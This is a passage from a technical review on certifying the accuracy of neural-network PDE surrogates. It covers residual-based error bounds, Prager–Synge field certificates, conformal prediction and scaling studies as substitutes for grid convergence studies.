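The error therefore satisfies the same kind of equation as the solution, with the residual $r$ replacing the original source $f$. The network enters this equation only through $r$. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) bases its error bounds on this equation.

If solving the equation can enlarge a source by at most a factor of $C$, then the error $e$ and the residual $r$ satisfy $\|e\| \le C\,\|r\|$, where $C$ is the stability constant. Mismatches in the boundary and initial values add terms to this bound, each with its own constant.

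An earlier paper by the same group, Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2022), *Evaluating Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, works out the simplest case, $u' + \lambda u = f$. If the residual never exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the starting value is exact, then

$$|e(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

For a residual of 0.01 at time 5, the error bound is 0.005 when $\lambda = 2$, because old errors decay. The bound rises to 0.05 when $\lambda = 0$, because errors accumulate, and to 110 when $\lambda = -2$, because they grow exponentially. A constant residual of 0.01 would produce exactly these errors, so no better bound is possible from the size of the residual alone.

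### Poisson's equation on a line

The equation $-u'' = a$ describes, for example, the steady temperature of a heated rod of length $L$ whose ends have prescribed temperatures. Suppose an approximate solution has a residual $r$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and misses the end temperatures by at most $\delta$. Its error $e$ satisfies $-e'' = r$.

The proof compares the error with the parabola $\phi(x) = x(L-x)/2$, which is zero at both ends, satisfies $-\phi'' = 1$ and peaks at $L^2/8$ in the middle. Let

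$$w = \delta + \varepsilon\phi - e.$$

At both ends, $w$ is zero or positive. In between, $-w'' = \varepsilon - r \ge 0$, so the graph of $w$ never curves upwards and cannot dip below zero. Hence $e \le \delta + \varepsilon\phi$, and the same argument works for $-e$. The result is

$$|e| \le \frac{L^2}{8}\,\varepsilon + \delta.$$

Hsiang and colleagues applied this bound to one of the small neural operators whose residuals they had certified. With $L = 1$ and a residual of at most 0.1105, the first term is 0.0138. The mismatch at the ends adds 0.0024, giving an error bound of 0.0162. The true error was 0.0031, so the bound was about five times the true error, which is good enough for many purposes.

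The error reaches the bound only if the residual has its maximum size and the same sign along the whole rod. Real residuals oscillate, so their effects partly cancel. A residual of $\varepsilon\sin k\pi x$ causes an error of $\varepsilon/(k\pi)^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1105$, the error is 0.011 with one half-wave along the rod and 0.0001 with ten.

### Much larger gaps for other equations

Hsiang and colleagues converted the other residuals in the same way. The Burgers figures are root-mean-square values, and the rest are maxima.

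| Equation | Certified residual | Certified error bound | True error | Bound divided by true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.1105 | 0.0162 | 0.0031 | 5 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.935 | 0.372 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Burgers | 0.2703 | 1.023 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz | 0.2833 | 18.03 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |

Looseness in the certified residuals explains little of these gaps. For the Helmholtz equation, it accounts for less than 0.04 of the bound of 18.03. The rest of the gap comes from the stability constant, which is set by the largest error that a residual of a given size can cause.

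The Helmholtz equation, $-u'' - \kappa^2 u = a$, describes waves of a single frequency, such as a steady tone in a pipe. Hsiang and colleagues deliberately put it close to resonance by choosing $\kappa^2 = (8\pi)^2 - 0.02$. An error in the shape of a wave with $n$ periods and height $A$ produces a residual of height

$$\left|(2\pi n)^2 - \kappa^2\right| A.$$

For $n = 4$ the factor is 0.02, and for $n = 5$ it is about 355. A residual of height 0.28 could therefore come from an error of 14 with four periods or 0.0008 with five. The true error is 0.0007, so this network's mistakes probably lie almost entirely away from the resonant wave, but we cannot tell that from the maximum of the residual. Exactly at resonance, the residual cannot bound the error, because adding any multiple of the resonant wave to the solution leaves the residual unchanged.

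An engineer who knew the resonant frequency could measure the part of the residual at that frequency and divide only that part by 0.02. The measurement would have to be very accurate, because the true error of this network implies that this part is below about 0.000006.

The two-dimensional Poisson problem has no resonance, and its constant is again 1/8. Using the best possible constant for a unit square, about 0.074, would lower the bound only to 0.22, which is still 45 times the true error. The bound here is probably loose mainly because the residual oscillates rapidly, so its large maximum has little effect on the solution.

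For the Burgers equation, errors grow with time. Hsiang and colleagues show that the root-mean-square error obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\| \le \gamma(t)\,\|e\| + \|r\|,$$

where the growth rate $\gamma$ is high when the network's predicted velocity falls steeply from left to right, as it does in a steepening wave. Viscosity lowers it. The certified rates ranged from 1.5 to 9.6 and multiplied early errors by up to $e^{4.65}$, or about 105, by the end of the run. The network's mismatch with the starting values was at most 0.0023. Amplification turns this alone into 0.24, a hundred times the true final error.

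The problem is worse for chaotic equations. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with the settings in the same study, the amplification factor after 0.8 units of time is at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so no residual that a network is likely to achieve would give a useful guarantee.

### General bounds for equations that evolve in time

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derived a bound for a broad class of linear equations that evolve in time. It starts from how the equation behaves without a source. Suppose that any unforced solution with zero boundary values has, after a time $t$, at most $Me^{\omega t}$ times its initial size. If $r_0$ is the mismatch in the starting values and the network satisfies the boundary conditions exactly, then

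$$\|e(t)\| \le M e^{\omega t}\|r_0\| + \int_0^t M e^{\omega (t-s)}\,\|r(s)\|\,ds.$$

The first term accounts for the later effect of the initial mismatch. The integral adds up the residual at each earlier moment, scaled by how much its effect can have grown or decayed since then. For heat flow in a rod of length 1 with unit diffusivity and ends held at zero temperature, $M = 1$ and $\omega = -\pi^2$, so a residual of typical size 0.01 can cause an error of at most about 0.001.

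If a network satisfies the boundary conditions only approximately, the error bound needs another term, which grows with the largest boundary mismatch so far. The extended bound applies only if the equation limits the effect of boundary disturbances. Hillebrecht and Unger give examples for the transport, heat, Navier–Stokes and Klein–Gordon equations.

$M$ and $\omega$ are known for few equations, especially on complicated domains, so *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2025) computes them for a series of conventional discretizations and takes the limit. The paper also extends the boundary mismatch smoothly into the domain and subtracts it, which turns it into an extra source inside. The equation then no longer has to damp disturbances, but the bound includes the rate at which the boundary mismatch changes, which must also be small. In tests on the heat equation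 and on slow viscous flow around a cylinder, the bound stayed above the true error.

A computer can calculate only finitely many members of such a series, so without a proof of how close they are to the limit, the guarantee depends on the discretizations having converged. An engineer would have to check this convergence much as in a grid study, but only once for each equation and domain rather than for every network.

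The 2023 paper by Liu, Huang and Protopapas covers simpler equations, but its constants are easier to find:

- Linear ordinary differential equations with constant coefficients, and systems of them. The bound follows from the roots of the characteristic polynomial, which play the part of $\lambda$ above.
- Ordinary differential equations with one small nonlinear term, such as the Duffing equation for a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The method expands the solution in powers of the small coefficient and bounds each part, but ignores the powers it leaves out.
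- First-order linear partial differential equations in two variables, $a\,v_x + b\,v_y + c\,v = f$. Along certain curves, these reduce to the simple equation for $u' + \lambda u$.

When the curves are hard to compute, the paper bounds the error over the whole domain by the largest value of $|r/c|$. In the paper's test, this bound was about ten times the largest true error throughout training. The paper requires only that $c$ is never zero, but the bound can fail when $c$ is negative. For $v' - v = f$ on a line of length 1, with the value at the left end prescribed, a constant residual of 0.01 causes an error of 0.017 at the right end, which exceeds the bound of 0.01. This problem did not arise in the paper's test because $c$ was between 1 and 5.

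These algorithms also take the largest residual from a dense set of sample points. A strict guarantee would need a certified maximum instead.

### Solving for the error

A stability constant gives a pessimistic error bound because the bound depends only on the residual's size, not its shape. Solving $Te = r$ for the actual residual would take both into account, but for a linear equation this requires as much computation as solving the original problem. Two recent methods reduce that computation.

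In *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) solve an auxiliary problem on a simpler shape that contains the true domain or fits inside it, where fast solvers are available. Its solution measures the residual by the effect it can have on the error, so rapid oscillations count for less. The method gives both lower and upper bounds on the error, and if they are close, neither is very pessimistic. It covers steady problems and time-dependent, diffusion-like problems.

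Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, estimate the error of neural operators for nonlinear equations. Let $R(u)$ be the residual of a candidate solution and $R'(u_\theta)$ its linear approximation near the network's answer. The estimate $\hat e$ is the solution of

$$R'(u_\theta)\,\hat e = R(u_\theta).$$

This is one step of Newton's method, starting from the network's prediction. An example with a single unknown number instead of a field shows how well it works. The equation $u^3 + u = 10$ has the solution 2. If a network predicts 2.1, the residual is 1.361 and the slope is 14.23, so dividing the first by the second gives an estimated error of 0.0956, while the true error is 0.1. For a prediction of 2.01, the estimate is 0.00995 and the true error is 0.01. Making the prediction ten times more accurate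 therefore makes the error estimate about a hundred times more accurate.

Singh and colleagues prove the general version under these conditions:

- The linear approximation changes at a limited rate, at most $L$, between the network's answer and the exact one.
- The linearized equation has a stability constant of at most $\gamma$.
- The same $L$ and $\gamma$ hold for almost every input, and the mean squared error over all inputs is finite.

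The average mistake in the estimate is then at most $\gamma L/2$ times the mean squared error. The bound still contains a stability constant, but the constant now multiplies the square of the error, so it has little effect when the network is already accurate. For a linear equation, $L = 0$ and the estimate is exact apart from the error of the numerical solve.

The result is only an estimate, because a guaranteed bound would require values for $L$ and $\gamma$ and some limit on the unknown error. The calculation also uses a finite-element mesh, which adds discretization error, though an engineer can refine the mesh in the usual way.

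Singh and colleagues used the estimates to train a model that corrects the network. On a nonlinear reaction–diffusion problem, the average errors of two uncorrected operators levelled off at about 6.5% and 9.5%, even with 8,192 solved examples. With 512 solved examples and 512 error estimates, the corrected versions reached about 1%, so the estimates must have captured most of the real error.

One study of tumour growth linearized only the last time step and took the fields that step depends on from other networks. This avoided about 250 nonlinear solves per estimate, but any error in those fields passes into the estimate undetected.

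### Two fields in place of a stability constant

For some problems an older idea, which William Prager and John Synge published in 1947, bounds the error without any stability constant. Dovelos applies it to the heart-electrode problem, in which the electric potential $u$ satisfies $\nabla\cdot(\sigma\nabla u) = 0$ and $\sigma$ is the conductivity. The solver has to return two fields:

- A potential $v$ with exactly the prescribed values on the electrode and the ground.
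- A current $F$ that conserves charge exactly and does not flow through insulating walls.

The potential need not satisfy the differential equation, and the current need not match the potential. In the exact solution, the current is $\sigma\nabla u$, up to a sign convention. The theorem states that

$$\|\sigma\nabla v - F\|^2 = \|\sigma\nabla v - \sigma\nabla u\|^2 + \|F - \sigma\nabla u\|^2,$$

where the norm measures electrical power. This is Pythagoras's theorem for fields. The two errors are at right angles because $v - u$ vanishes at the terminals and $F - \sigma\nabla u$ neither creates charge nor leaks through the walls. A program can compute the left side without knowing $u$. Its square root $\eta$ is an upper limit on the error of either field.

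The two fields also give upper and lower bounds on the impedance. For example, suppose two parallel paths connect a terminal at 1 volt to ground. One path has resistors of 1 and 3 ohms in series, and the other has two 2-ohm resistors in series. Each path has a resistance of 4 ohms, so their combined resistance is 2 ohms.

If a surrogate wrongly puts both midpoints at 0.5 volts, the dissipated power would be 0.583 watts. The true voltages minimize power, so the resistance is at least $1/0.583 = 1.71$ ohms. If the surrogate also wrongly splits a current of 1 ampere into 0.6 and 0.4, the dissipated power would be 2.08 watts. The true split also minimizes power, so the resistance is at most 2.08 ohms. The resistance therefore lies between 1.71 and 2.08 ohms, even though both guesses are wrong, and better guesses would narrow this range.

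Dovelos's checker is a separate program that reads only the two fields and a written specification of the problem. It tests the boundary values and charge conservation exactly, then computes upper and lower bounds on the integrals using 256-bit arithmetic that tracks rounding. If a solver returns only a potential, another program, the adapter, computes a suitable current, which takes about as much computation as a second solve.

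The exact conservation of charge matters a great deal. A related method, the functional majorant, accepts any current $y$ that does not cross the insulating walls and adds a penalty for the charge it creates:

$$\|\sigma\nabla v - \sigma\nabla u\| \le \|\sigma\nabla v - y\| + \frac{C_F}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}}\,\|\nabla\cdot y\|_{L^2}.$$

$C_F$ is a kind of stability constant, here 31.8 mm. Dovelos tried the majorant on a very accurate solution, using a current computed by simple averaging. The first term was 0.0000145, but the penalty was 3,100, compared with about 0.10 for the field itself. Almost all of the penalty came from two cells one nanometre wide beside the electrode. A more carefully built current would lower it, so this test shows a weakness of simple averaging rather than of majorants in general.

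### Faulty solvers that passed a grid study

The certificate exposed all five of Dovelos's faulty solvers. The true impedance is 93.95 ohms.

| One-line bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
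| Blood and tissue conductivities swapped | 136.7 | Refuted: true value between 88.62 and 93.98 |
| Weight for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | Refuted: true value between 40.34 and 93.98 |
| Factor of $2\pi$ missing from the current | 590.0 | Refuted: true value between 93.90 and 93.98 |

The first bug is the hardest to notice because it changes the impedance by only 0.2%. The checker found it by comparing the boundary values with the specification, not through the error bound. In the swapped-conductivity and missing-$2\pi$ cases, the limit that ruled out the answer came from the adapter's current. Much of the protection therefore came from an independent second calculation.

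A program written by a language model failed in another way, by leaving the potential at zero everywhere except on the electrode. It reported about 0.00006 ohms, and its answers also converged smoothly. The certified interval, about 0.00006 to 93.98 ohms, was consistent with the reported value but far too wide to support it.

The certificate also worked on the correct finite-element package. The certified interval contained the true impedance every time on the coarse-cornered meshes where the grid study's band narrowly missed it. A converged grid study still estimates local quantities more tightly, because the checker applies the same overall $\eta$ to every small region of tissue.

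### Certificates for individual surrogate predictions

Dovelos then certified two kinds of learned surrogate. The reduced-order surrogates combine a few patterns extracted from earlier solutions, and a small network predicts only how much of each pattern to use. Every combination conserves charge, and the program sets the boundary values exactly, so each prediction has its own certificate. One of the two reduced-order surrogates is the small one described earlier, whose only input is the conductivity ratio. The other also takes the electrode's length.

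The comparison method was split conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out examples to set an interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of such cases, here 90%. Its guarantee holds on average over inputs from the same distribution as those examples.

| Surrogate | Test inputs | Certified width, relative to the impedance | Certified intervals containing the true value | Conformal intervals containing it |
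|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Inside training range | 0.000002% to 0.002% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One input | Outside | 0.8% to 15% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two inputs | Inside | 0.00006% to 0.002% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs | Outside | 0.27% to 25% | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Outside the training range, the conformal intervals covered none of the 14 tests, and the errors were at least nine times the half-width of the interval. Conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage there, so these misses do not violate its guarantee, but the intervals gave no indication that the predictions were unreliable. The certified intervals widened as the predictions got worse, which is what an engineer needs from an error estimate. A prediction took about a millisecond and the check about a second.

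Dovelos notes that, once the patterns are available, a conventional calculation with 12 of them would also produce a certificate without the network. The network therefore contributes less to this success than it might seem.

The Fourier neural operators, which predict the potential freely at every grid point, gave valid but useless bounds. For one that used a uniform 0.2 mm grid, the certified lower limits were at most 0.14 ohms, although the true impedances ranged from 30 to 264 ohms. Even the correct solution, sampled on that grid, gave no better bounds, so the grid was too coarse near the electrode for a useful certificate.

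Another operator predicted both fields directly on the fine grid that the checker uses. Its median error on a typical test was only 0.36 millivolts for a 1-volt field, but its certified intervals were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance. Some cells on this grid are only a nanometre thick, so an error of 0.1 millivolts across one of them creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. The impedance computed from the predicted potential was 98% to 99% too low, so the wide intervals correctly reflected a bad prediction.

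Training the operator on the power in its errors narrowed the intervals about tenfold. Projecting the original operator's output onto the 12 patterns narrowed them to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance, which is still too wide. Dovelos trained these operators on only 32 or 64 examples and did not tune them, so better ones might do well.

These results come from one problem in a single-author case study, with five bugs that the author chose and three programs written by language models. The checker, the adapter and Dovelos's solver also share the code that decides which grid points lie on a boundary, so a mistake there would affect all three. The theorem requires a linear, steady problem of the same general type as heat conduction. Similar certificates exist for problems where the conductivity rises with the field, but Dovelos did not test one. In its current form, the method does not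 apply to the Burgers equation or to other flows that change with time.

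## Can a study of network size and data replace a grid convergence study?

A modeller can train the same surrogate on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, measure the test error each time, and extrapolate the curve to predict the error at 8,000. The curve is sometimes regular enough for this prediction to be accurate. Such a scaling study resembles a grid convergence study, but it estimates the model's average error on cases with known answers. Solution verification estimates the error in a particular solution when the exact answer is unknown. The test error also falls at very different rates on different problems, and for most networks no theory gives the rate in advance.

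The exception is the part of a neural operator's error that comes from computing on a finite grid. An engineer can estimate that part by ordinary grid refinement.

### What would take the place of the grid spacing?

A grid convergence study needs one quantity to refine, a known rate at which the error should fall, and a regular approach to the limit. A network has at least five quantities one can increase, including the number of collocation points (the points where a PINN's training checks the equation), but none of them meets all three conditions.

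| Quantity increased | Can it be refined alone? | Is the rate known? | Does the error fall regularly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | No, wider networks often need more data | Only as an upper bound, for networks that training may not find | No, it can rise |
| Depth | No, deeper networks need different training settings | As for width | No, deeper networks can be harder to train |
| Training examples | Only until the network's size limits the error | Seldom | Often, until it levels off |
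| Collocation points | Only until the network's size limits the error | Yes, for the sampling error of a fixed network | No, more points can make training harder |
| Training steps | Yes, but only the optimization error shrinks | Only for idealized training | No, training can stall far from the minimum |

The number of training examples is the closest equivalent to grid spacing, which is why most scaling studies vary it. Other quantities can still affect the result. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) studies networks that replace a slow calculation in particle physics. If the amount of computation used for training is below a certain threshold, the network performs as if it were smaller or had seen fewer examples. A curve that flattens may therefore only show that the modeller stopped training too soon.

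Depth is the hardest dimension of a network to refine. *PDEInvBench* (2026) trained neural operators to infer an equation's parameters from its solution, and enlarged them from 0.5 million to 50 million network parameters. Nearly all the growth was in width, from 16 channels to 200, because neural operators deeper than about four to six layers are known to be difficult to train. A grid study that refined only one direction would miss the error from the others.

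### Fitting a rate and a floor

Suppose that the test error at $N$ examples follows

$$e(N) = E + C\,N^{-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate and $E$ is a floor that more data cannot remove. Three errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, measured at $N$, $2N$ and $4N$ examples, determine both:

$$\beta = \log_2\frac{e_1 - e_2}{e_2 - e_3}, \qquad E = \frac{e_1e_3 - e_2^2}{e_1 + e_3 - 2e_2}.$$

This is Richardson extrapolation again, applied to measured errors instead of computed answers. Suppose the error falls from 0.080 to 0.050 to 0.035 as the data is doubled twice. The improvements are 0.030 and 0.015, so each is half the previous one and the convergence rate is 1. If this pattern continues, the remaining improvements add up to 0.015, which leaves an error floor of 0.020.

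Now suppose that the middle network had started from a different random seed and its error had come out 10% higher or lower.

| Middle error | Fitted rate | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 1.8 | 0.031 |
| 0.050 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| 0.055 | 0.3 | −0.045 |

An error cannot be negative, so the last fit is impossible. The floor turns negative once the middle error exceeds 0.053, the geometric mean of the other two, which takes an increase of only 6%. At 0.0575 the two improvements are equal and the formula gives no floor. The formula is so sensitive because its denominator, here 0.015, is a small difference between larger numbers.

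A scaling study therefore needs more than three sizes and several networks at each size.

### Smooth and discontinuous problems

De Hoop, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Cost-Accuracy Trade-Off In Operator Learning With Neural Networks*, made one of the earlier systematic comparisons. They trained four kinds of neural operator, including the DeepONet and the Fourier neural operator (FNO), on four problems:

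- From the force on a two-dimensional fluid, predict its vorticity (local rotation) at a later time.
- From the wave speed at each point of a square, predict a wave field that obeys the Helmholtz equation.
- From the load on a fibre-reinforced solid, predict the stress inside it.
- From the starting shape of a signal with sudden jumps, predict its shape after it has moved along a line.

The first two problems have smooth outputs, and the last two have outputs with jumps. De Hoop and colleagues varied the number of training examples and the size of the networks, which ranged from 16 to 512 neurons per layer, or from 2 to 32 channels for the FNO.

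On the smooth problems, the error fell roughly as $N^{-1/2}$ for all but the smallest networks, so four times as many examples halved it. An average over random samples converges at the same rate. The smallest networks' error levelled off early because they lacked the capacity to use more data. On the problems with jumps, the error generally fell more slowly and levelled off at every network size. De Hoop and colleagues attribute this to the networks' limited ability to represent such outputs. Some of these networks build their output from a fixed set of patterns, which tend to oscillate near a jump.

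They also fitted a power law to the FNO's error against the amount of computation per prediction, using the same architecture and 10,000 training examples for all four problems. The exponents were 1.129 for the fluid, 0.725 for the wave field, 0.093 for the stress and 0.0025 for the moving signal. Ten times the computation would therefore divide the error by about 13, 5, 1.2 and 1.006. A second-order solver also loses accuracy at a jump, but an engineer knows what order to expect when the solution has no jump and can recognize the shortfall.

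Enlarging a network sometimes made it less accurate. On the stress problem, widening the network increased the error for three of the four kinds of operator at every amount of data tested, because they overfitted the training data. On the wave problem, adding a third hidden layer to part of the DeepONet also increased the error. De Hoop and colleagues suspect that training caused this second increase, since a deeper network should be able to represent at least as much as a shallower one.

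### A plateau in porous rock

In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) studied a modified FNO on Darcy flow, the slow flow of a fluid through porous rock. The input is a map of the rock's permeability, which is either 1 or 10 in irregular patches, and the output is the pressure. They kept the network fixed and doubled the training data three times.

| Training examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
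|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative test error | 0.918% | 0.682% | 0.556% | 0.491% |
| Rate since the previous size | | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Huang and Stuart report an overall decay of about $N^{-0.30}$ and note that the improvement slows. The last row shows that the rate falls by more than half, whereas it would stay constant under a power law.

A power law with a floor describes these errors much better. Fitted to the first three alone, it predicts an error of 0.489% for 8,000 examples, close to the measured 0.491%, while a plain power law fitted to the same three predicts 0.426%. The choice of fit matters for planning. A plain power law through all four points suggests that 1.4 million examples would bring the error down to 0.1%. The fit with a floor, applied to the last three points, gives a rate of 0.95 and a floor of 0.42%, so no amount of data would bring the error that low.

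The floor is still uncertain. If the error at 4,000 examples had been 3% higher, the same formula would have given a floor of 0.25%.

Nor do the numbers explain where the floor comes from. Huang and Stuart describe the error of a neural operator as a sum of three terms:

$$\text{error} \approx c_{\text{disc}}\,h_{\text{eff}}^{\,q} + c_{\text{data}}\,N^{-\beta} + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

The first term covers the grid and the limits of the architecture, where $h_{\text{eff}}$ is the coarsest scale. The second is the effect of finite data, and the third is the optimization error. Adding data shrinks only the second, so $E$ in the fit is the sum of the other two. At 8,000 examples, Huang and Stuart also doubled the network's channels and Fourier frequencies and added a layer, but the error fell only from 0.491% to 0.470%. They suggest that the fixed grid or incomplete training now limits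 the accuracy. Better optimizers have removed apparent error floors in PINNs, and Huang and Stuart mention second-order methods as a possible remedy here too.

On the same problem, a finite-element solver kept improving as its grid got finer. Its observed order was about 1.1, well below the formal order of 2, because the permeability jumps between patches. An engineer could still use that order in a grid study, with a larger safety factor.

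Huang and Stuart's third test, the air pressure on the surface of a car, shows another source of a floor. With about 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 points on the surface, the average error was 13.50%, 12.66% and 12.03%. The three-point formula puts the floor at about 10%, though three values are weak evidence. Huang and Stuart attribute part of the error to variability in the simulations that supplied the training data. Such variability can be large. In their own runs on the finest mesh, stopping the flow solver after 2,000 iterations instead of 7,000 changed the surface pressure by about 12%. If the training data contain such scatter, a larger network can't remove it.

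### How far measured rates vary

Rates above 1 also occur. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports power laws over several orders of magnitude in data and network size for three quite different architectures. The exponents reached 2.3, while earlier studies had typically found values below 1. The paper does not establish whether such high exponents are common, and it recommends measuring them case by case. An engineer who observes a rate of 0.3 therefore cannot tell whether something is wrong or the problem is hard.

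*Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) comes closest to providing a formal order. It derives rates for neural operators built from transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The predicted rate depends on how smooth the operator is and on the intrinsic dimension of its inputs, which is the number of independent quantities needed to describe an input. For example, if every input is a sum of three fixed waves with adjustable heights, the intrinsic dimension is 3, even if the program stores each input as 1,000 numbers.

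In experiments on the Burgers equation and the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves, the error followed the predicted law as the data grew, including its dependence on intrinsic dimension. This is encouraging because an engineer can often work out the intrinsic dimension in advance. But like the approximation theorems for PINNs, these theorems give only upper bounds for a specially constructed network, so the predicted rate can't serve as a formal order.

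### Rates that samples cannot deliver

Approximation theorems often guarantee much faster rates than anyone measures. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested this with fully connected ReLU networks trained on samples of known functions. Even for extremely smooth functions, the networks rarely got beyond four correct digits in single or double precision, although training had driven the loss far lower. Polynomial fitting by compressed sensing, which looks for a solution with few important terms, reliably reached six or seven digits.

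Adcock and Dexter also proved that some architecture and training procedure, used together, would match the polynomial method by making the network imitate polynomials. The shortfall in their experiments therefore comes more from standard training than from any inability of networks to represent the functions. But such a network would also share the polynomials' weakness on functions with jumps.

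A year later, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, showed that better training cannot close the gap in general. They considered all functions that a network with $n$ weights can approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is large, a small network is enough, but an algorithm still has to find it from $N$ samples of the function. In $d$ dimensions, no algorithm can guarantee that the largest error falls faster than $N^{-1/d}$, however large $\alpha$ is. In ten dimensions, guaranteeing an error ten times smaller takes at least $10^{10}$ times as many samples.

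Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened the result for average errors and gave a simpler proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Place $N$ samples anywhere in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, and surround each with a small cube that extends $\tfrac14 N^{-1/d}$ in every direction. Together the small cubes fill at most half of the volume.
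2. A randomly chosen point therefore has at least an even chance of lying outside all of them. Put a narrow bump there, small enough to be zero at every sample.
3. The algorithm sees only zeros. It must return the same answer whether the true function is the bump or the bump turned upside down.
4. These two functions differ by twice the size of the bump, so for at least one of them the answer is wrong by the full size of the bump.

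Even 10,000 samples leave large empty regions in ten dimensions. At least half of the cube is about 0.1 or more away from every sample in at least one direction.

The bump fills about $1/N$ of the volume, so if its height stays the same, its root-mean-square size shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$. A network with limited weights can't produce a very narrow bump at full height, so the height must also shrink. This raises the limit on the rate slightly, to at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1d$. In ten dimensions, the best guaranteed rate is no more than 0.6, and a tenfold reduction in the average error takes at least 46 times as many samples.

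A neural operator takes functions as inputs, so its input space has infinitely many dimensions. For the classes of DeepONets and FNO-like operators that Grohs and colleagues studied, the guaranteed root-mean-square error cannot fall faster than $N^{-1/2}$. The largest error over a range of inputs has no guaranteed power-law rate.

These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every function in the class. A particular function can be easier, so the fitted rate of 0.95 for Darcy flow does not contradict the theorem. For the same reason, the limits can't serve as a formal order, and a rate above or below $\tfrac12$ is not a sign of an error. The limits do rule out using a theorem about how well networks can approximate to justify an extrapolation that assumes a fast rate, because such a theorem does not establish that samples are enough to find the network.

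Polynomials have no such gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender cite a classical result that, for functions with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives in $d$ dimensions, algorithms using $N$ samples can achieve an error of order $N^{-\alpha/d}$, the rate expected from counting the polynomial's coefficients. With four derivatives in two dimensions, doubling the samples should cut the error to about a quarter. An engineer can compare the observed rate with this predicted one.

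### Refining the grid of a neural operator

A neural operator also has a grid error, because it stores continuous functions as values on a grid. Engineers can study this error much as they would a solver's. *Discretization Error of Fourier Neural Operators* (Trautner, Lanthaler and Stuart, 2024) analysed it for a Fourier neural operator with fixed weights. The error falls as a power of the grid spacing, and the smoothness of the input determines the exponent.

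Most of this error is aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because the grid is too coarse. *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators* (2023) shows how it arises in an input made of waves with at most 20 cycles. A grid of 41 points captures such an input exactly, but applying the activation function creates faster waves that the grid can't represent. Squaring is a simple stand-in for an activation. The square of $\sin(2\pi\cdot 20x)$ is

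$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot 40x),$$

which has 40 cycles. At the 41 grid points, a cosine with 40 cycles has exactly the same values as a cosine with one cycle. The next layer therefore receives a slow wave that isn't there.

Not every architecture has a useful limit as the grid is refined. According to *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025), layers that compute an integral converge if the numerical integration rule does. An ordinary convolution combines each grid point with a few neighbours, which are closer together on finer grids. In the limit, the layer uses only the value at a single point, which is usually not what the designer wanted.

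For an operator that does converge, the engineer can keep the trained weights, evaluate the same input on three grids and calculate a GCI from the answers. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 1.000 and the network returns 1.046, 1.034 and 1.031 on successively doubled grids. The observed order is 2, the extrapolated value is 1.030 and the GCI is 0.12%, which is a sound estimate of the grid error. The remaining 3% is learning error, which this test can't detect, just as a grid study could not detect the bugs in Dovelos's solvers.

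The training grid also matters in practice. *Operator Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that the error from training an operator on one grid and using it on a finer one is more relevant, and calls for a general theory of this case. *Controlling Statistical, Discretization, and Truncation Errors in Learning Fourier Linear Operators* (2024) supplies part of that theory by bounding the error for the linear core of an FNO layer, separating the effects of the grid, the finite data and the limited number of frequencies. Extending the bounds to complete networks is still an open problem.

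*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (Yen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the training grid on a problem with an exact answer. The operators had to map a polynomial $u$ to $0.5\,u' + 2u^2$. Each training set contained 250 functions, with outputs given at 10 to 150 points. The team trained about 46,000 operators across all its experiments.

On evenly spaced points, the error of most architectures hardly fell beyond 75 points. The exception was the FNO, which was much more accurate when the test grid was the same as the training grid. This complicates the three-grid test, because an FNO's weights can adapt to the aliasing on its training grid. Moving to a finer grid may then take its output further from the true solution even though successive answers converge. An engineer should include the training grid among the three and report the answer from that grid.

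The ranking of the architectures also changed. The FNO had the lowest average error with 150 points, but DeepONets tended to do best with 10 evenly spaced points. Choosing different random points for each training function helped some architectures greatly, reducing the error of two of them almost tenfold at 10 points. The error at 10 points therefore depends on where the points lie as well as how many there are, so a single grid spacing can't fully describe the sampling.

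### When a scaling study is worth running

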